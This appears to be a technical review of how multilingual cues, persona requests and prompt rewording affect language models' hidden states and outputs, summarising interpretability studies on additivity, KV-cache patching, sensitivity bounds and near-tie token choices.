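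Most errors favored the language other than English. When given English sentences containing Chinese phrases, GPT-5.1 replied in English only 8.8% of the time. A finished chat model therefore won't necessarily switch to English by mistake, even if its middle layers default to English. Oh and colleagues found that the reply's language followed superficial cues, including the proportion of each script in the prompt and the language of the prompt's last word. The language of the first word had no comparable effect.

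Even text that a model should ignore can change the language of its reply. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) put a Hindi sentence before English trivia questions, stating that it was irrelevant and should be ignored. Llama-3.1-8B still used Devanagari, the script of Hindi, in 58% of its replies, compared with at most 1.2% for four other models. One of the four, Llama-3.2-3B, has the same tokenizer, so the tokenizer alone can't explain the difference. Llama-3.1-8B's measured accuracy fell by 29 points, but much of the drop came from the scoring, which accepted only answers in English. Of 148 answers that had been correct without the Hindi sentence and were in Devanagari with it, 120 still had the right meaning.

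Mixing languages in a prompt also affects the model's hidden states. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the same factual questions in English, in another language and in two mixtures, one with English grammar and one with the other language's grammar. The researchers subtracted a mixed question's similarity to the version in the other language from its similarity to the English version, so a positive score means it is closer to English. In the upper half of the layers, the average score was +0.25 with English grammar and −0.32 with the other language's grammar, and the gap was widest in the final 30% of layers. The models also answered mixed questions worse than English ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, their answers averaged 14.8 for English questions, 11.3 for mixtures with English grammar and 8.7 for mixtures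 with the other language's grammar. When the researchers kept the words the same and changed only their order, the language of the words determined which version the hidden state was closer to, and the grammar affected only how much closer it was.

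## A worked example: a pirate captain who answers in Spanish

The prompt that asks for a pirate captain who answers in Spanish makes two changes to the baseline, an assistant that answers in English. The other two prompts make one change each. Comparing all four shows whether the two requests work independently or whether the effect of one depends on the other. A chat model might write replies like these invented ones:

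| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Air scatters blue light more than red light, so the sky looks blue. | El aire dispersa la luz azul más que la roja, por eso el cielo se ve azul. |
| Pirate | Arrr, matey! The air scatters blue light more than red, so the sky be blue. | ¡Arrr, grumete! El aire dispersa la luz azul más que la roja, por eso el cielo se ve azul. |

The pirate's Spanish reply is more than a mixture of words from the pirate's English reply and the assistant's Spanish one. It includes "grumete" (cabin boy), which appears in neither, and the dialect in "the sky be blue" has no close equivalent in Spanish. The model's hidden states might still combine more simply than the words do.

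### Two effects and their interaction

To compare hidden states, researchers need a token that all four prompts share, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Let $h_{AE}$ be the state there, in some layer, for the assistant in English, and let $h_{PE}$, $h_{AS}$ and $h_{PS}$ be the states for the pirate in English, the assistant in Spanish and the pirate in Spanish. The persona effect, the language effect and the joint effect are changes from the baseline:

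$$\Delta_{\text{persona}} = h_{PE} - h_{AE}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{language}} = h_{AS} - h_{AE}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{joint}} = h_{PS} - h_{AE}.$$

The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the two separate effects leave unexplained:

$$I = \Delta_{\text{joint}} - \Delta_{\text{persona}} - \Delta_{\text{language}} = (h_{PS} - h_{AS}) - (h_{PE} - h_{AE}).$$

The first bracket on the right is the effect of the pirate request when the reply is in Spanish, and the second is its effect when the reply is in English. The interaction is zero if the request moves the state by the same vector in both languages.

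Here is an example with invented vectors of two numbers each:

| Prompt | State | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, English | (1, 1) | none |
| Pirate, English | (3, 1.2) | (2, 0.2) |
| Assistant, Spanish | (1.1, 4) | (0.1, 3) |
| Pirate, Spanish | (2.9, 4.4) | (1.9, 3.4) |

Adding both separate effects to the baseline gives (3.1, 4.2), the additive prediction for the joint prompt. The actual state is (2.9, 4.4), so the interaction is (−0.2, 0.2). Its length is 0.28, about 7% of the joint effect's length of 3.89. The persona and language effects are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.13, but perpendicular effects can still have a large interaction.

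The two requests together can produce a word that neither would produce alone, even if their effects on the hidden states don't interact. If their effects on the final layer's states add, so do their effects on the logits, apart from the effect of the last rescaling step, and adding logits multiplies odds. Suppose that "grumete" and "friend" are single tokens, that the baseline odds of "grumete" against "friend" are 1 to 1,000,000, and that the pirate request multiplies these odds by 1,000 and the Spanish request by 10,000. "Grumete" remains unlikely under either request alone, at 1 to 1,000 for the pirate request and 1 to 100 for the Spanish one. Under both, the odds are 10 to 1 for "grumete". We therefore can't tell from the replies alone whether the effects interact in the hidden states.

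### Through the joint prompt

All four prompts begin with "You are a". At "pirate captain", the causal mask blocks attention to the language word, which comes later, so the language effect and the interaction are both zero. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) used ten pairs of identities to test which layers matter for a persona. The largest effects came from patching the feed-forward networks in layers 1 to 3 and the attention in layers 9 to 11. The paper hypothesizes that the early feed-forward networks build up information about the persona at the identity tokens, and that the middle attention layers then use it.

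The state at "Spanish" starts with a language effect and no persona effect, but the two effects can interact from the first attention step onward. If attention weights never changed and each layer only applied attention, the effects would add exactly, as they would in the toy model with three positions. Any interaction comes from changes in the attention weights, the feed-forward networks and the rescaling of vectors between steps.

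"Why is the sky blue?" is the same in all four prompts, but the model's states at its tokens and at the template markers that follow can reflect both requests. The last prompt token matters most for the start of the reply because, as *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, attention has by then mixed information from the whole prompt into its state. The persona may affect that state in earlier layers than the choice of Spanish does. In Qian and Scherrer's translation tests, models settled on a specific language other than English only in the late layers.

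The first token of a reply can determine much of what follows. If it is "¡", which opens the pirate's Spanish reply, the rest is very unlikely to be in English. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) compared token probabilities over the first 20 tokens of replies with and without an added constraint, and found that the constraint led to a different kind of reply within the opening tokens. For example, Llama 3.1 8B started an explanation of gradient descent with a formatted heading when unconstrained and with plain prose when constrained.

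After a few words of Spanish, the reply is evidence that the next word should be Spanish too. Xiang tested how long this lasts by letting two small models continue freely from pairs of prompts that differed in one word, in phrasing, in genre or in language. After 512 tokens, a simple classifier given only a short stretch of the new text could still identify the prompt's language with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, where guessing would give 50%. It could no longer detect the other differences. When Xiang put the same human-written text after both prompts instead, the trace of the prompt's language in the hidden states faded about as fast as the trace of a single changed word. The generated text therefore seems to keep the language going, although in each test scene between 4 and 11 of Qwen's 32 continuations switched language, mostly to Chinese.

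*Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the probabilities of individual tokens. Changing how the prompt framed the text had a strong effect at first, but the effect faded as the text grew longer.

The words already in a reply probably help the model stay in Spanish more than they help it stay in character as the pirate. Every Spanish word is a cue to continue in Spanish, but most of the pirate's explanation of the sky is the same as the assistant's, so it gives little cue to continue as the pirate.

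### When the two effects add up

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, used the same two-by-two design with a persona and a task instead of a persona and a language, in prompts of the form "As Warren Buffett, recommend a book". Each combination of persona and task, which Xu calls a cell, had four prompts: one with both baselines, one with only the persona changed, one with only the task changed, and one with both changed. The baseline persona was "a thoughtful person", and the baseline task was to advise someone facing a difficult decision.

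Xu ran a grid of 12 cells on three small chat models, Gemma 2 2B and the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The grid combined Warren Buffett, Karl Marx, Yoda and Maya Angelou with three tasks: commenting on universal basic income, writing a haiku about Monday mornings and recommending a book. Xu ran another grid of 48 cells on only Gemma and the smaller Qwen model. It combined eight longer descriptions, such as a doctor with 25 years of practice, with six tasks.

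For each cell, Xu took the joint prompt and replaced the hidden state at one position in one layer with the additive prediction. The test then measured how much this changed the model's probabilities over the ten tokens it would normally have written. The measure was KL divergence, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the vocabulary:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

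It is zero when the distributions are identical. If a model's probabilities for two candidate tokens change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.04. If they change to 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0.37. The table gives Xu's medians over all the cells, in the order of the layers listed:

| Model | Cells | Layers | Last prompt token | First reply token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 6, 10, 14 | 0.0004, 0.033, 0.371 | 0.002, 0.005, 0.049 |
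| Gemma 2 2B | 48 | 10, 14, 18 | 0.072, 0.229, 0.518 | 0.017, 0.056, 0.157 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12 | 7, 11, 15 | 0.022, 0.026, 0.065 | 0.027, 0.050, 0.118 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48 | 7, 15, 20 | 0.030, 0.112, 0.198 | 0.018, 0.095, 0.231 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12 | 9, 14, 20 | 0.031, 0.030, 0.074 | 0.021, 0.045, 0.104 |

The additive prediction worked well in early and middle layers and less well in later ones. The figures at the second reply token were mostly similar to those at the first. Xu observes that the sum stays accurate further into the network at the reply tokens than at the last prompt token, though this is clearest in Gemma. In the later Qwen layers, the first reply token had the higher divergence.

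The early-layer results are weak evidence that the effects add. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that early-layer states at the last prompt token differ little between prompts, and later layers can still get information about the persona and the task from earlier tokens. Substituting the plain baseline state might therefore have caused little divergence too. Xu's tables do not include that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the low divergence is due to the sum being right.

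The interactions were also much larger than the 7% in the invented example. At layer 14 of Gemma, on the 12-cell grid, the median cosine similarity between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects was 0.874 at the last prompt token and 0.935 at the first reply token. At those similarities, the sum must differ from the joint effect by at least 49% and 35% of the joint effect's length, respectively. Xu suggests that the rescaling before the next layer removes part of the difference, but did not test this. A large interaction in the hidden state can evidently have only a modest effect on the next few words.

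### Removing the vector or the text

Xu also tested whether the additive state preserves what a persona talks about. Xu paired each of the eight longer personas with three tasks that asked for a review of a plan or design, making 24 cells. For each persona, Xu listed words in advance, such as "redundancy" for the engineer and "feel heard" for the counsellor, and checked whether any appeared in an 80-token reply. Xu made all the changes to hidden states at the last prompt token in layer 14.

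| Condition | Replies with a persona word |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, no change | 16 of 24 (66.7%) |
| Full prompt, additive state put in | 14 of 24 (58.3%) |
| Full prompt, persona effect subtracted | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| No persona text | 1 of 24 (4.2%) |

Xu takes the additive state's result as confirmation that this state carries the persona into the reply, but the next row undermines that interpretation, because the model used persona words just as often after Xu had subtracted the persona effect. The word lists include some ordinary phrases, such as "for example" for the teacher, but accidental matches were probably rare, since only one reply without the persona text matched its list.

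This probably happens because the model attends to the persona text again while it generates the reply. The subtraction changes one vector but leaves the keys and values for the persona description in the KV cache. The last prompt token can attend to that description again in the layers above 14, and every token of the reply can attend to it in all layers. The model can therefore recover the persona from the cache within a few steps of losing it at one position.

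The reverse experiment supports this. Xu replaced the persona description with "a thoughtful person", put the persona back as a vector at the last prompt token, and measured the KL divergence from the probabilities under the full prompt:

| What Xu put into the prompt without the persona text | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.05 |
| Additive state, layer 14 | 2.84 |
| True state from the full prompt, layer 14 | 2.64 |
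| Additive state, layers 10, 12 and 14 | 2.81 |
| Additive state, nine layers from 6 to 22 | 3.01 |

The additive state closed only 7% of the gap. Even the true state closed only 13%, so errors in the sum were not the main problem. Using more layers did not help, and Xu suggests that fixing the state in many layers prevents the model from doing its normal computation between them.

Replacing one state had a much larger effect in Qian and Scherrer's translation tests, where it switched up to 94% of outputs to English. They counted changes of language rather than comparing probabilities, so the results aren't directly comparable. But the difference makes sense if a first word in English is enough to keep a translation in English, while the model has to keep drawing on the prompt for a doctor's or a pirate's point of view.

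### What the model rereads

Xu's experiments support rereading indirectly, since Xu never blocked or altered the persona's stored keys and values. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) altered them in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*. They told Llama 3.1 8B to speak as Nurse Reyes, a terse emergency nurse, and asked why a sourdough starter had died. At every step of the reply, they overwrote some of the cache with keys and values from a run in which the model spoke as Priya, an anxious coding bootcamp graduate. Then they counted Priya's typical phrases, such as "um", "oh no" and "bootcamp".

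Overwriting layers 9 to 20 produced 15.5 of these phrases per 100 words, and the text stayed varied. Overwriting layers 1 to 8 produced almost none. Overwriting layers 21 to 31 produced 10.5, but with heavy repetition, and overwriting the whole cache produced 24.8, with some repetition.

Priya's cache also contained the words of her own reply, and those words could have caused the change. To check, the researchers ran both system messages over the same reply tokens and swapped the middle layers again. Priya's phrases still appeared, at 10.7 per 100 words, and the hidden state in layer 28 moved towards Priya almost as far as before. This is good evidence that stored keys and values can carry a persona into a reply, but it comes from one model, one pair of characters and one question. Counting "um" and "oh no" can also make broken text look anxious.

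The cache can also determine the language of a reply. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, trained copies of three models to reply in German whatever the prompt asked. They then gave the original models the keys and values that the trained copies had computed for a prompt, and the original models replied in German too. When they gave the trained copies the original models' keys and values, the copies mostly stopped replying in German. When they swapped the cache token by token, the output changed mainly at a few tokens of the system message and the chat template, including the last prompt token. The user's question had little effect. The tokens with the most effect were the same in every training example, which may be why the training affected them most. If the prompt itself asks for Spanish, the language of the reply might depend on different tokens.

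Even if the model attends to the prompt while replying, it need not attend to the words "pirate captain". In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) changed one field in a prompt and traced the effect on a later decision, in models from four families. By the end of the prompt, tokens after the field already held a conclusion based on it. Li calls these stored conclusions notes. The field's own keys and values accounted for less than 1% of the decision. A pirate reply may likewise depend mostly on information about the persona stored at the tokens of "Answer in Spanish", the question and the template markers. Neither Xu's experiments nor those of Sun and colleagues can distinguish this from direct attention to the persona words.

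Li also found an exception. Models that answered directly ignored an edit to the stored field when the notes stayed the same, but when an 8-billion-parameter model reasoned in writing first, its decision matched the edited field every time. Written reasoning seems to make the model consult the original words again.

If replies depend on rereading, making reply tokens attend more to an instruction should strengthen its effect. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that extra attention increases an instruction's influence relative to the rest of the prompt. Xiang tried this with the system message "answer only in French" and replies of 2,048 tokens. With the extra attention, the share of replies entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and from 84% to between 94% and 100% for the 1.5-billion-parameter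 version. But the share of the larger model's outputs whose second half discussed the instruction also rose, from 19% to at least 56%, partly because Xiang forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended.

### From tasks to languages

Xu's prompts and replies were all in English, so applying the study's results to "Answer in Spanish" is an inference. That inference is weakest in late layers, where Xu's sums were least accurate and where the output language seems to be set.

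Work by Yoo and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large the interaction between persona and language might be. Their Assistant Axis for each language is a persona effect averaged over 30 roles, with the sign reversed. Subtracting the Spanish axis from the English one therefore gives an interaction of the kind defined above.

The English and Spanish axes have a cosine similarity of 0.91, so they differ by at least 41% of either one's length. Some of this is sampling noise, since two separate extractions of the English axis had a similarity of 0.97, a difference of at least 25%. The Chinese axis had a similarity of only 0.62 to the English one and was about a fifth longer. A persona request probably moves the model in a somewhat different direction in each language. However, Yoo and colleagues translated their whole prompts, which may not have the same effect as an English prompt that asks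 for Spanish.

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tried combining a language vector with a vector for another kind of behaviour, brevity. They used four chat models and nine target languages, including Spanish, and added each vector in the layer where it worked best alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, that was layer 6 for language and layer 14 for brevity. They scored the replies on a combined measure of correct language, brevity and relevance to the question.

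The combination partly worked, but it generally scored lower than asking for a brief answer in the target language. Results varied widely between languages, and Llama 3.1 8B did worst of the four models. The researchers list as a success a German reply about vaccines that contains the ungrammatical phrase "Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit". The language and brevity vectors were nearly perpendicular in most layers but overlapped slightly in late ones, and the researchers suggest this overlap made the combination less reliable. The study did not include personas, so a pirate vector might combine with a Spanish one better or worse than brevity did.

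## Why prompts with the same meaning can get different answers

"Why is the sky blue?" and "What makes the sky blue?" mean the same thing but contain different tokens, so they usually produce different hidden states at the last position, where the model predicts the next token. Liu and Chu derived a formula that links the distance between two such states to the change in the next token's probability.

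### An upper bound on the change

Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states at the last position, in the same layer, for two prompts with the same meaning. Let $p(y \mid h)$ be the probability of some next token $y$, such as the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Close to $h_0$, the log probability changes almost in a straight line, so

$$\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0) \approx g \cdot (h_1 - h_0).$$

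The vector $g$ is the gradient of the log probability of $y$ at $h_0$. Each entry gives the rate at which that log probability changes as the corresponding number in the hidden state increases. This is a first-order Taylor approximation, so it leaves out terms that depend on the square and higher powers of the distance.

A dot product equals the two vectors' lengths multiplied together and then by the cosine of the angle between them. Since a cosine is never above 1 or below −1,

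$$\left|\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0)\right| \lesssim \lVert g \rVert \cdot \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert.$$

The right-hand side is the upper bound. Its first factor is how strongly the token's log probability responds to small changes in the state, and its second is how far the rewording moves the state.

In an invented example, the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. A rewording that shifts the state by (3, 4), a distance of 5, has a bound of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The estimated change is also 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.5, which would make the token about 12 times as likely. A shift of (4, −3) has the same length and the same bound, but the estimated change is 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.

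### Tests on eleven small models

Liu and Chu tested 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the largest with 4 billion parameters. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets into 12 templates, with openings such as "Please answer the following question". In Llama-3.2-3B, on one set of science questions, the distance between states grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank with depth, but not enough to offset this growth, so the bound rose, as it did in every model and dataset.

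Language models move prompts with the same meaning apart, and Liu and Chu argue that this makes it hard for the models to give both prompts the same probabilities. In an image classifier, by contrast, pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through the first three of its four stages. Within each family of language models, the bound also rose with PromptSensiScore, which measures how often changing the template turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. However, each family had only two or three models.

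A more direct test used activation patching to give both prompts the same state at a chosen layer, which sets the distance between their states to zero. In Qwen1.5-4B without patching, the log probability of the right answer differed between the two prompts by 2.49 on average, a factor of about 12 in probability. Overwriting the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the difference to 1.66. Doing so halfway through reduced it to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73, a factor of about 2. All 11 models followed the same pattern.

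The remaining difference presumably comes from the unchanged keys and values at earlier positions. The experiment is good evidence that the last position's state carries much of a rewording's effect. It is weaker evidence that the effect depends on the distance between the two states, because the replacement removes every difference between them, including the direction of that difference. The steady improvement with depth is unsurprising, because the prediction depends only on the last position's state after the final layer, and overwriting that state would remove the whole difference in any model.

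### What a large bound leaves open

A large bound allows a large change in probability but doesn't show that one occurs. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) measures how differences between prompts line up with the output in 18 models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. One set of prompts had 14 groups, each containing 16 versions of a question that differed in phrasing, format and surrounding clutter but had the same meaning and one-token answer. In the ten instruction-tuned models, the directions along which the hidden states varied most were, on average, about 84 degrees from the direction that raises the predicted token's logit. At that angle, only about a tenth of a shift contributes to the logit. In the final layer, the angle was about 73 degrees and the share was nearly three tenths.

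Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the models may not have learned this arrangement. Guda's directions reflect differences between the questions as well as differences in wording. Even so, the bound probably overstates the effect of most rewordings.

The bound can also be too low, because the straight line is accurate only for small shifts. Suppose that only two tokens are possible and the first leads by 3 logits, which gives it a probability of 0.95. A larger lead would barely raise that probability, so the slope of its log probability with respect to the lead is only about 0.05. If a rewording put the first token 3 logits behind, the straight line would predict a fall of 0.28 in its log probability, but the true fall is 3. The same method predicts a change of 5.7 when it starts from the reworded prompt.

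Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, checked this approximation against true effects by changing single components, such as attention heads, in models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. Most of the error came from nonlinear steps later in the network. Adding the next term of the Taylor series, $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$, reduced the error in 13 of 14 cases. Here $\delta$ is the shift and $H$ describes how the gradient changes.

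Liu and Chu compare whole residual-stream states, and *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) says the approximation is known to do particularly badly there. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) suggests one reason. In that study, moving a state gradually from one prompt's value to another's hardly changed the output for long stretches, then changed it sharply at a boundary. A gradient measured within one of those stretches gives little indication of the boundary. Liu and Chu acknowledge that their approximation may introduce errors and plan to add higher-order terms.

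The distance also grows partly because the states themselves get longer. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the residual stream gets longer from layer to layer unless what each layer adds points against it. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth in length by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. If two states grew by the same factor without changing direction, the distance between them would also grow by that factor.

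Liu and Chu rescaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1 before comparing them. They evidently did not do this for the language models, because two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, and Llama's were 70 apart. Their comparison of the two kinds of network therefore uses different measures. Longer vectors cannot explain all of the growth in distance, since the distance started near zero, and Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that changes of task also grew with depth relative to the states' length. Greater length also does not raise the bound by itself. If a layer's states were all twice as long and the later layers compensated, the distance would double and the gradient would halve, leaving the bound unchanged.

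A bigger problem is that the formula covers only one position. The difference in log probability at the output is the same whichever layer the researchers use to estimate it. But if two Llama prompts both end in "Answer:", their last tokens start from the same embedding, so the formula gives a bound of zero at the embedding layer even if the model answers the prompts differently. The bound may therefore rise in later layers because the rewording's effect gradually reaches the last position, rather than because the model is separating the two meanings.

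### Which edits move the hidden state most

Liu and Chu compared typos, formatting edits and paraphrases by making one, two or three changes to each prompt. Typos replaced, added, dropped or swapped letters. Formatting edits changed a space, a capital letter or a punctuation mark. For paraphrases, GPT-5.4 replaced words with equivalents. In most combinations of model and dataset, typos moved the hidden state furthest and paraphrases least. Liu and Chu attribute this to tokenization, since a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar fragments, while a paraphrase leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged.

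In Chan and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, replacing 5% of words with synonyms changed the continuations by 0.13 on their scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of the effect of typos in 5% of characters. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by editing the same share of words, about 10%, for each type of change in French test questions. Keyboard typos lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 4.0 percentage points, and missing accents had a smaller effect in all six models.

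Formatting can still matter a great deal when it changes the tokens. *TokDrift* (2025) changed the spacing in code and found that, for some changes, the hidden states differed substantially from those for the original code, even in the middle layers.

Other comparisons give no general rule. Liu and Chu replaced one word with a near-synonym in either the first or second half of the template. The later edit moved the state further in the smaller Qwen1.5 models, but the earlier edit did in the largest one. They also compared synonyms with misaligned tokens, which they produced by adding, dropping or moving words, but their paper contradicts itself on which has the larger effect. Misaligned tokens do in the main text, while synonyms do in every case in the appendix.

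The number of changed words is a poor guide to the effect on a model's output, because the choice of replacement can matter as much. Chan and colleagues used the gradient to pick substitutes that would damage the model's predictions, and compared them with random tokens at the same positions. The chosen substitutes did more damage in all six models, though these edits did not preserve meaning.

Liu and Chu also estimated how much of the variation in the next token's logit came from the template and how much from the question. The template accounted for more in every model except the two smaller versions of GPT-2. This may partly reflect how the templates end. Some end with "Answer:", so a letter should come next, while others stop after the last option, where a new line would be just as natural. A template can also raise or lower the logits of all the letters together, which leaves their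 order unchanged. Liu and Chu found that the log probability of a wrong letter changed by about as much as that of the right one, which is consistent with a shared shift.

### Near-ties

Whether a rewording changes the model's choice depends on the gap between the two highest logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the gap is $\ln(0.51/0.49) = 0.04$. If a rewording shifts the gap by 0.1 towards the second token, the model picks that token instead at temperature 0. With a gap of 3, the same shift lowers the first token's probability only from 0.953 to 0.948.

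*Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) tests whether disturbing a model's hidden state changes its output more often when the top two candidates for the next token are close. Five agents running on Qwen2.5-7B discuss which of three health insurance systems a country should adopt, with the model always picking the most likely token. The researchers added a vector to the last position's hidden state in a late layer and checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed. At least one changed in 604 of 5,120 trials where the gap between the top two candidates had been small, but none changed in the 2,560 trials where it had been large, even though the largest vectors were as long as the hidden state.

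The direction of the vectors also mattered. Vectors that followed the gradient towards a smaller gap changed the text in 43% of trials, while vectors of the same size in the opposite direction changed it in 2.5%. A bound based only on distance would be the same for both.

Yu and colleagues sorted the questions that each model had answered correctly by the gap in probability between its top two answers. In all six models, edits to the questions turned right answers into wrong ones most often in the quarter with the smallest gaps. For example, Qwen3-14B correctly answered 300 to a division problem, and gave the same answer after some of the accents were removed from the text. Those edits had already changed the probability of that answer, and removing one more accent made the model choose a different answer.

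Uncertainty can therefore help predict which answers will change. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested this with a model that answers questions about medical images. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. Given one answer that changed under rewording and one that did not, the changed answer had the higher entropy about 82% of the time. Some confident answers must also have changed, so low entropy does not guarantee that an answer is stable.

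### How one token changes the rest

A small shift in logits is more likely to change a long reply than a short one, because the model chooses again at every token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compared 32,640 token choices by a small Qwen model when inputs were run alone and in a batch. Rounding differences changed 62 choices, all among the 4.3% with the smallest gaps between the top two tokens. If a 200-token reply had the same share of these near-ties, it would contain about nine. Rewording a prompt usually shifts logits more than rounding does, so it could change more of the choices.

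Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by giving models identical prompts and changing only the 16-bit number format, which alters the rounding. At temperature 0, between 49% and 100% of replies differed, depending on the model and test. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, gave different replies to 59 of 100 mathematics problems, and in 24 of those 59 pairs the replies also differed in length. The median gap was about 0.00001 where the replies diverged, compared with 5.9 at matched points in replies that stayed the same.

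Two outputs can be worded differently and still give the same answer. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote short programs, only 26% were identical under the two formats, but in 98% of cases both versions passed the tests or both failed. On mathematics problems, where a wrong step can affect every later one, changing the format made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right for 19% of prompts.

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai followed 15 altered messages through the rest of the agents' discussion. All 15 left a lasting difference in the text, and 3 led to a different final decision. The researchers picked these cases because the text had already changed, so the result shows that a single token can affect a decision, but not how often.

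### A count that depends on the wording

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, traced a case in which rewording changes a factual answer. The prompt contains the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asks for the count. Llama-3.2-3B gave three different answers to five wordings. Venkatesh used the logit lens to read which number was leading before and after the feed-forward network in layer 26 of 28:

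| Wording, shortened | Leading before | Leading after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the number of times "apple" appears | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| How many times does the word "apple" appear | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tally the occurrences of "apple" | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Count "apple" in the list | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The list first, then the question | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With the first wording, 14 became the leading answer at layer 22, fell behind 10 at layer 24 and led again at layer 26. With the second, layer 26 also shifted the output towards 14, but by 1.06 logits instead of 1.75, and 10 stayed ahead. The two wordings may therefore differ only in whether the shift was large enough to put 14 ahead.

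Venkatesh argues that the model has the right count throughout and a late layer overwrites it, citing a probe that recovered the number of repetitions with high accuracy at every layer after the embedding. But each extra "apple" also makes the prompt one token longer, so the probe may have tracked the prompt's length. Replacing layer 26's feed-forward output with its average from another task changed the answer from 14 to 11, while setting the output to zero left it at 14. The layer contributes to the error, but neither change produced the correct answer of 10.

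Layer 26 doesn't explain the answers to the other wordings either. In the two cases that ended in 8, 8 was already the leading answer before that layer. For "Tally", later layers corrected the answer from 8 to 10. The model seems to reach its answer somewhat differently for each wording, though Venkatesh traced only one prompt for each.

The separator between the words also affected the answer. When Venkatesh put commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the apples, Llama-3.2-3B answered 10 every time, and layer 26 pushed towards the right answer instead of away from it. None of these separators corrected the count in the 1-billion-parameter version.

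## How much answers vary in tests

Llama-3.2-3B gave three different counts of ten apples when Venkatesh reworded the question. One question can't show how common such changes are, so researchers ask a model hundreds or thousands of questions, each in several wordings. They have reported effects ranging from less than one percentage point to more than 70, depending on the model, the kind of edit and the measure.

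### Range, sensitivity and POSIX

The simplest measure is the range, the accuracy with the best prompt minus the accuracy with the worst. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly with one prompt, 76% with a second and 71% with a third, the range is 9 percentage points. Because the range depends only on the best and worst prompts, it tends to grow as researchers test more prompts.

Errica, Sanvito and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Do Wrong*, proposed two measures for tasks in which a model sorts texts into classes. They ran each text with 30 rephrasings of the task description and recorded $p(c)$, the share of rephrasings that led to class $c$. Sensitivity is the entropy of these shares, divided by its highest possible value for $C$ classes:

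$$S = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{c} p(c) \ln p(c).$$

It is 0 if every rephrasing leads to the same class, and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all the classes. Consistency compares two texts, $x$ and $x'$, that belong in the same class:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} \left|p_x(c) - p_{x'}(c)\right|.$$

Suppose a model sorts questions into three classes, and it labels one question about a date "number" under 80% of the rephrasings and "entity" under 20%. The sensitivity for that question is 0.46. If a second question about a date gets each of those labels half the time, its sensitivity is 0.63, and the consistency of the pair is 0.7. Neither measure depends on accuracy, so a model that always picked the same wrong class would have a sensitivity of 0 and a consistency of 1.

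High sensitivity can also indicate an unclear task. When Llama 3 70B sorted questions by the type of answer they called for, the ten most sensitive questions were all about dates. "When is the summer solstice?" had a sensitivity of 0.67, and only 13 of the 30 rephrasings led to the correct class, "number". After Errica and colleagues added a sentence explaining that dates counted as numbers, the sensitivity fell to 0 and all 30 answers were correct. The explanation helped less with a question about the year John F. Kennedy was elected, where sensitivity fell only from 0.61 to 0.54.

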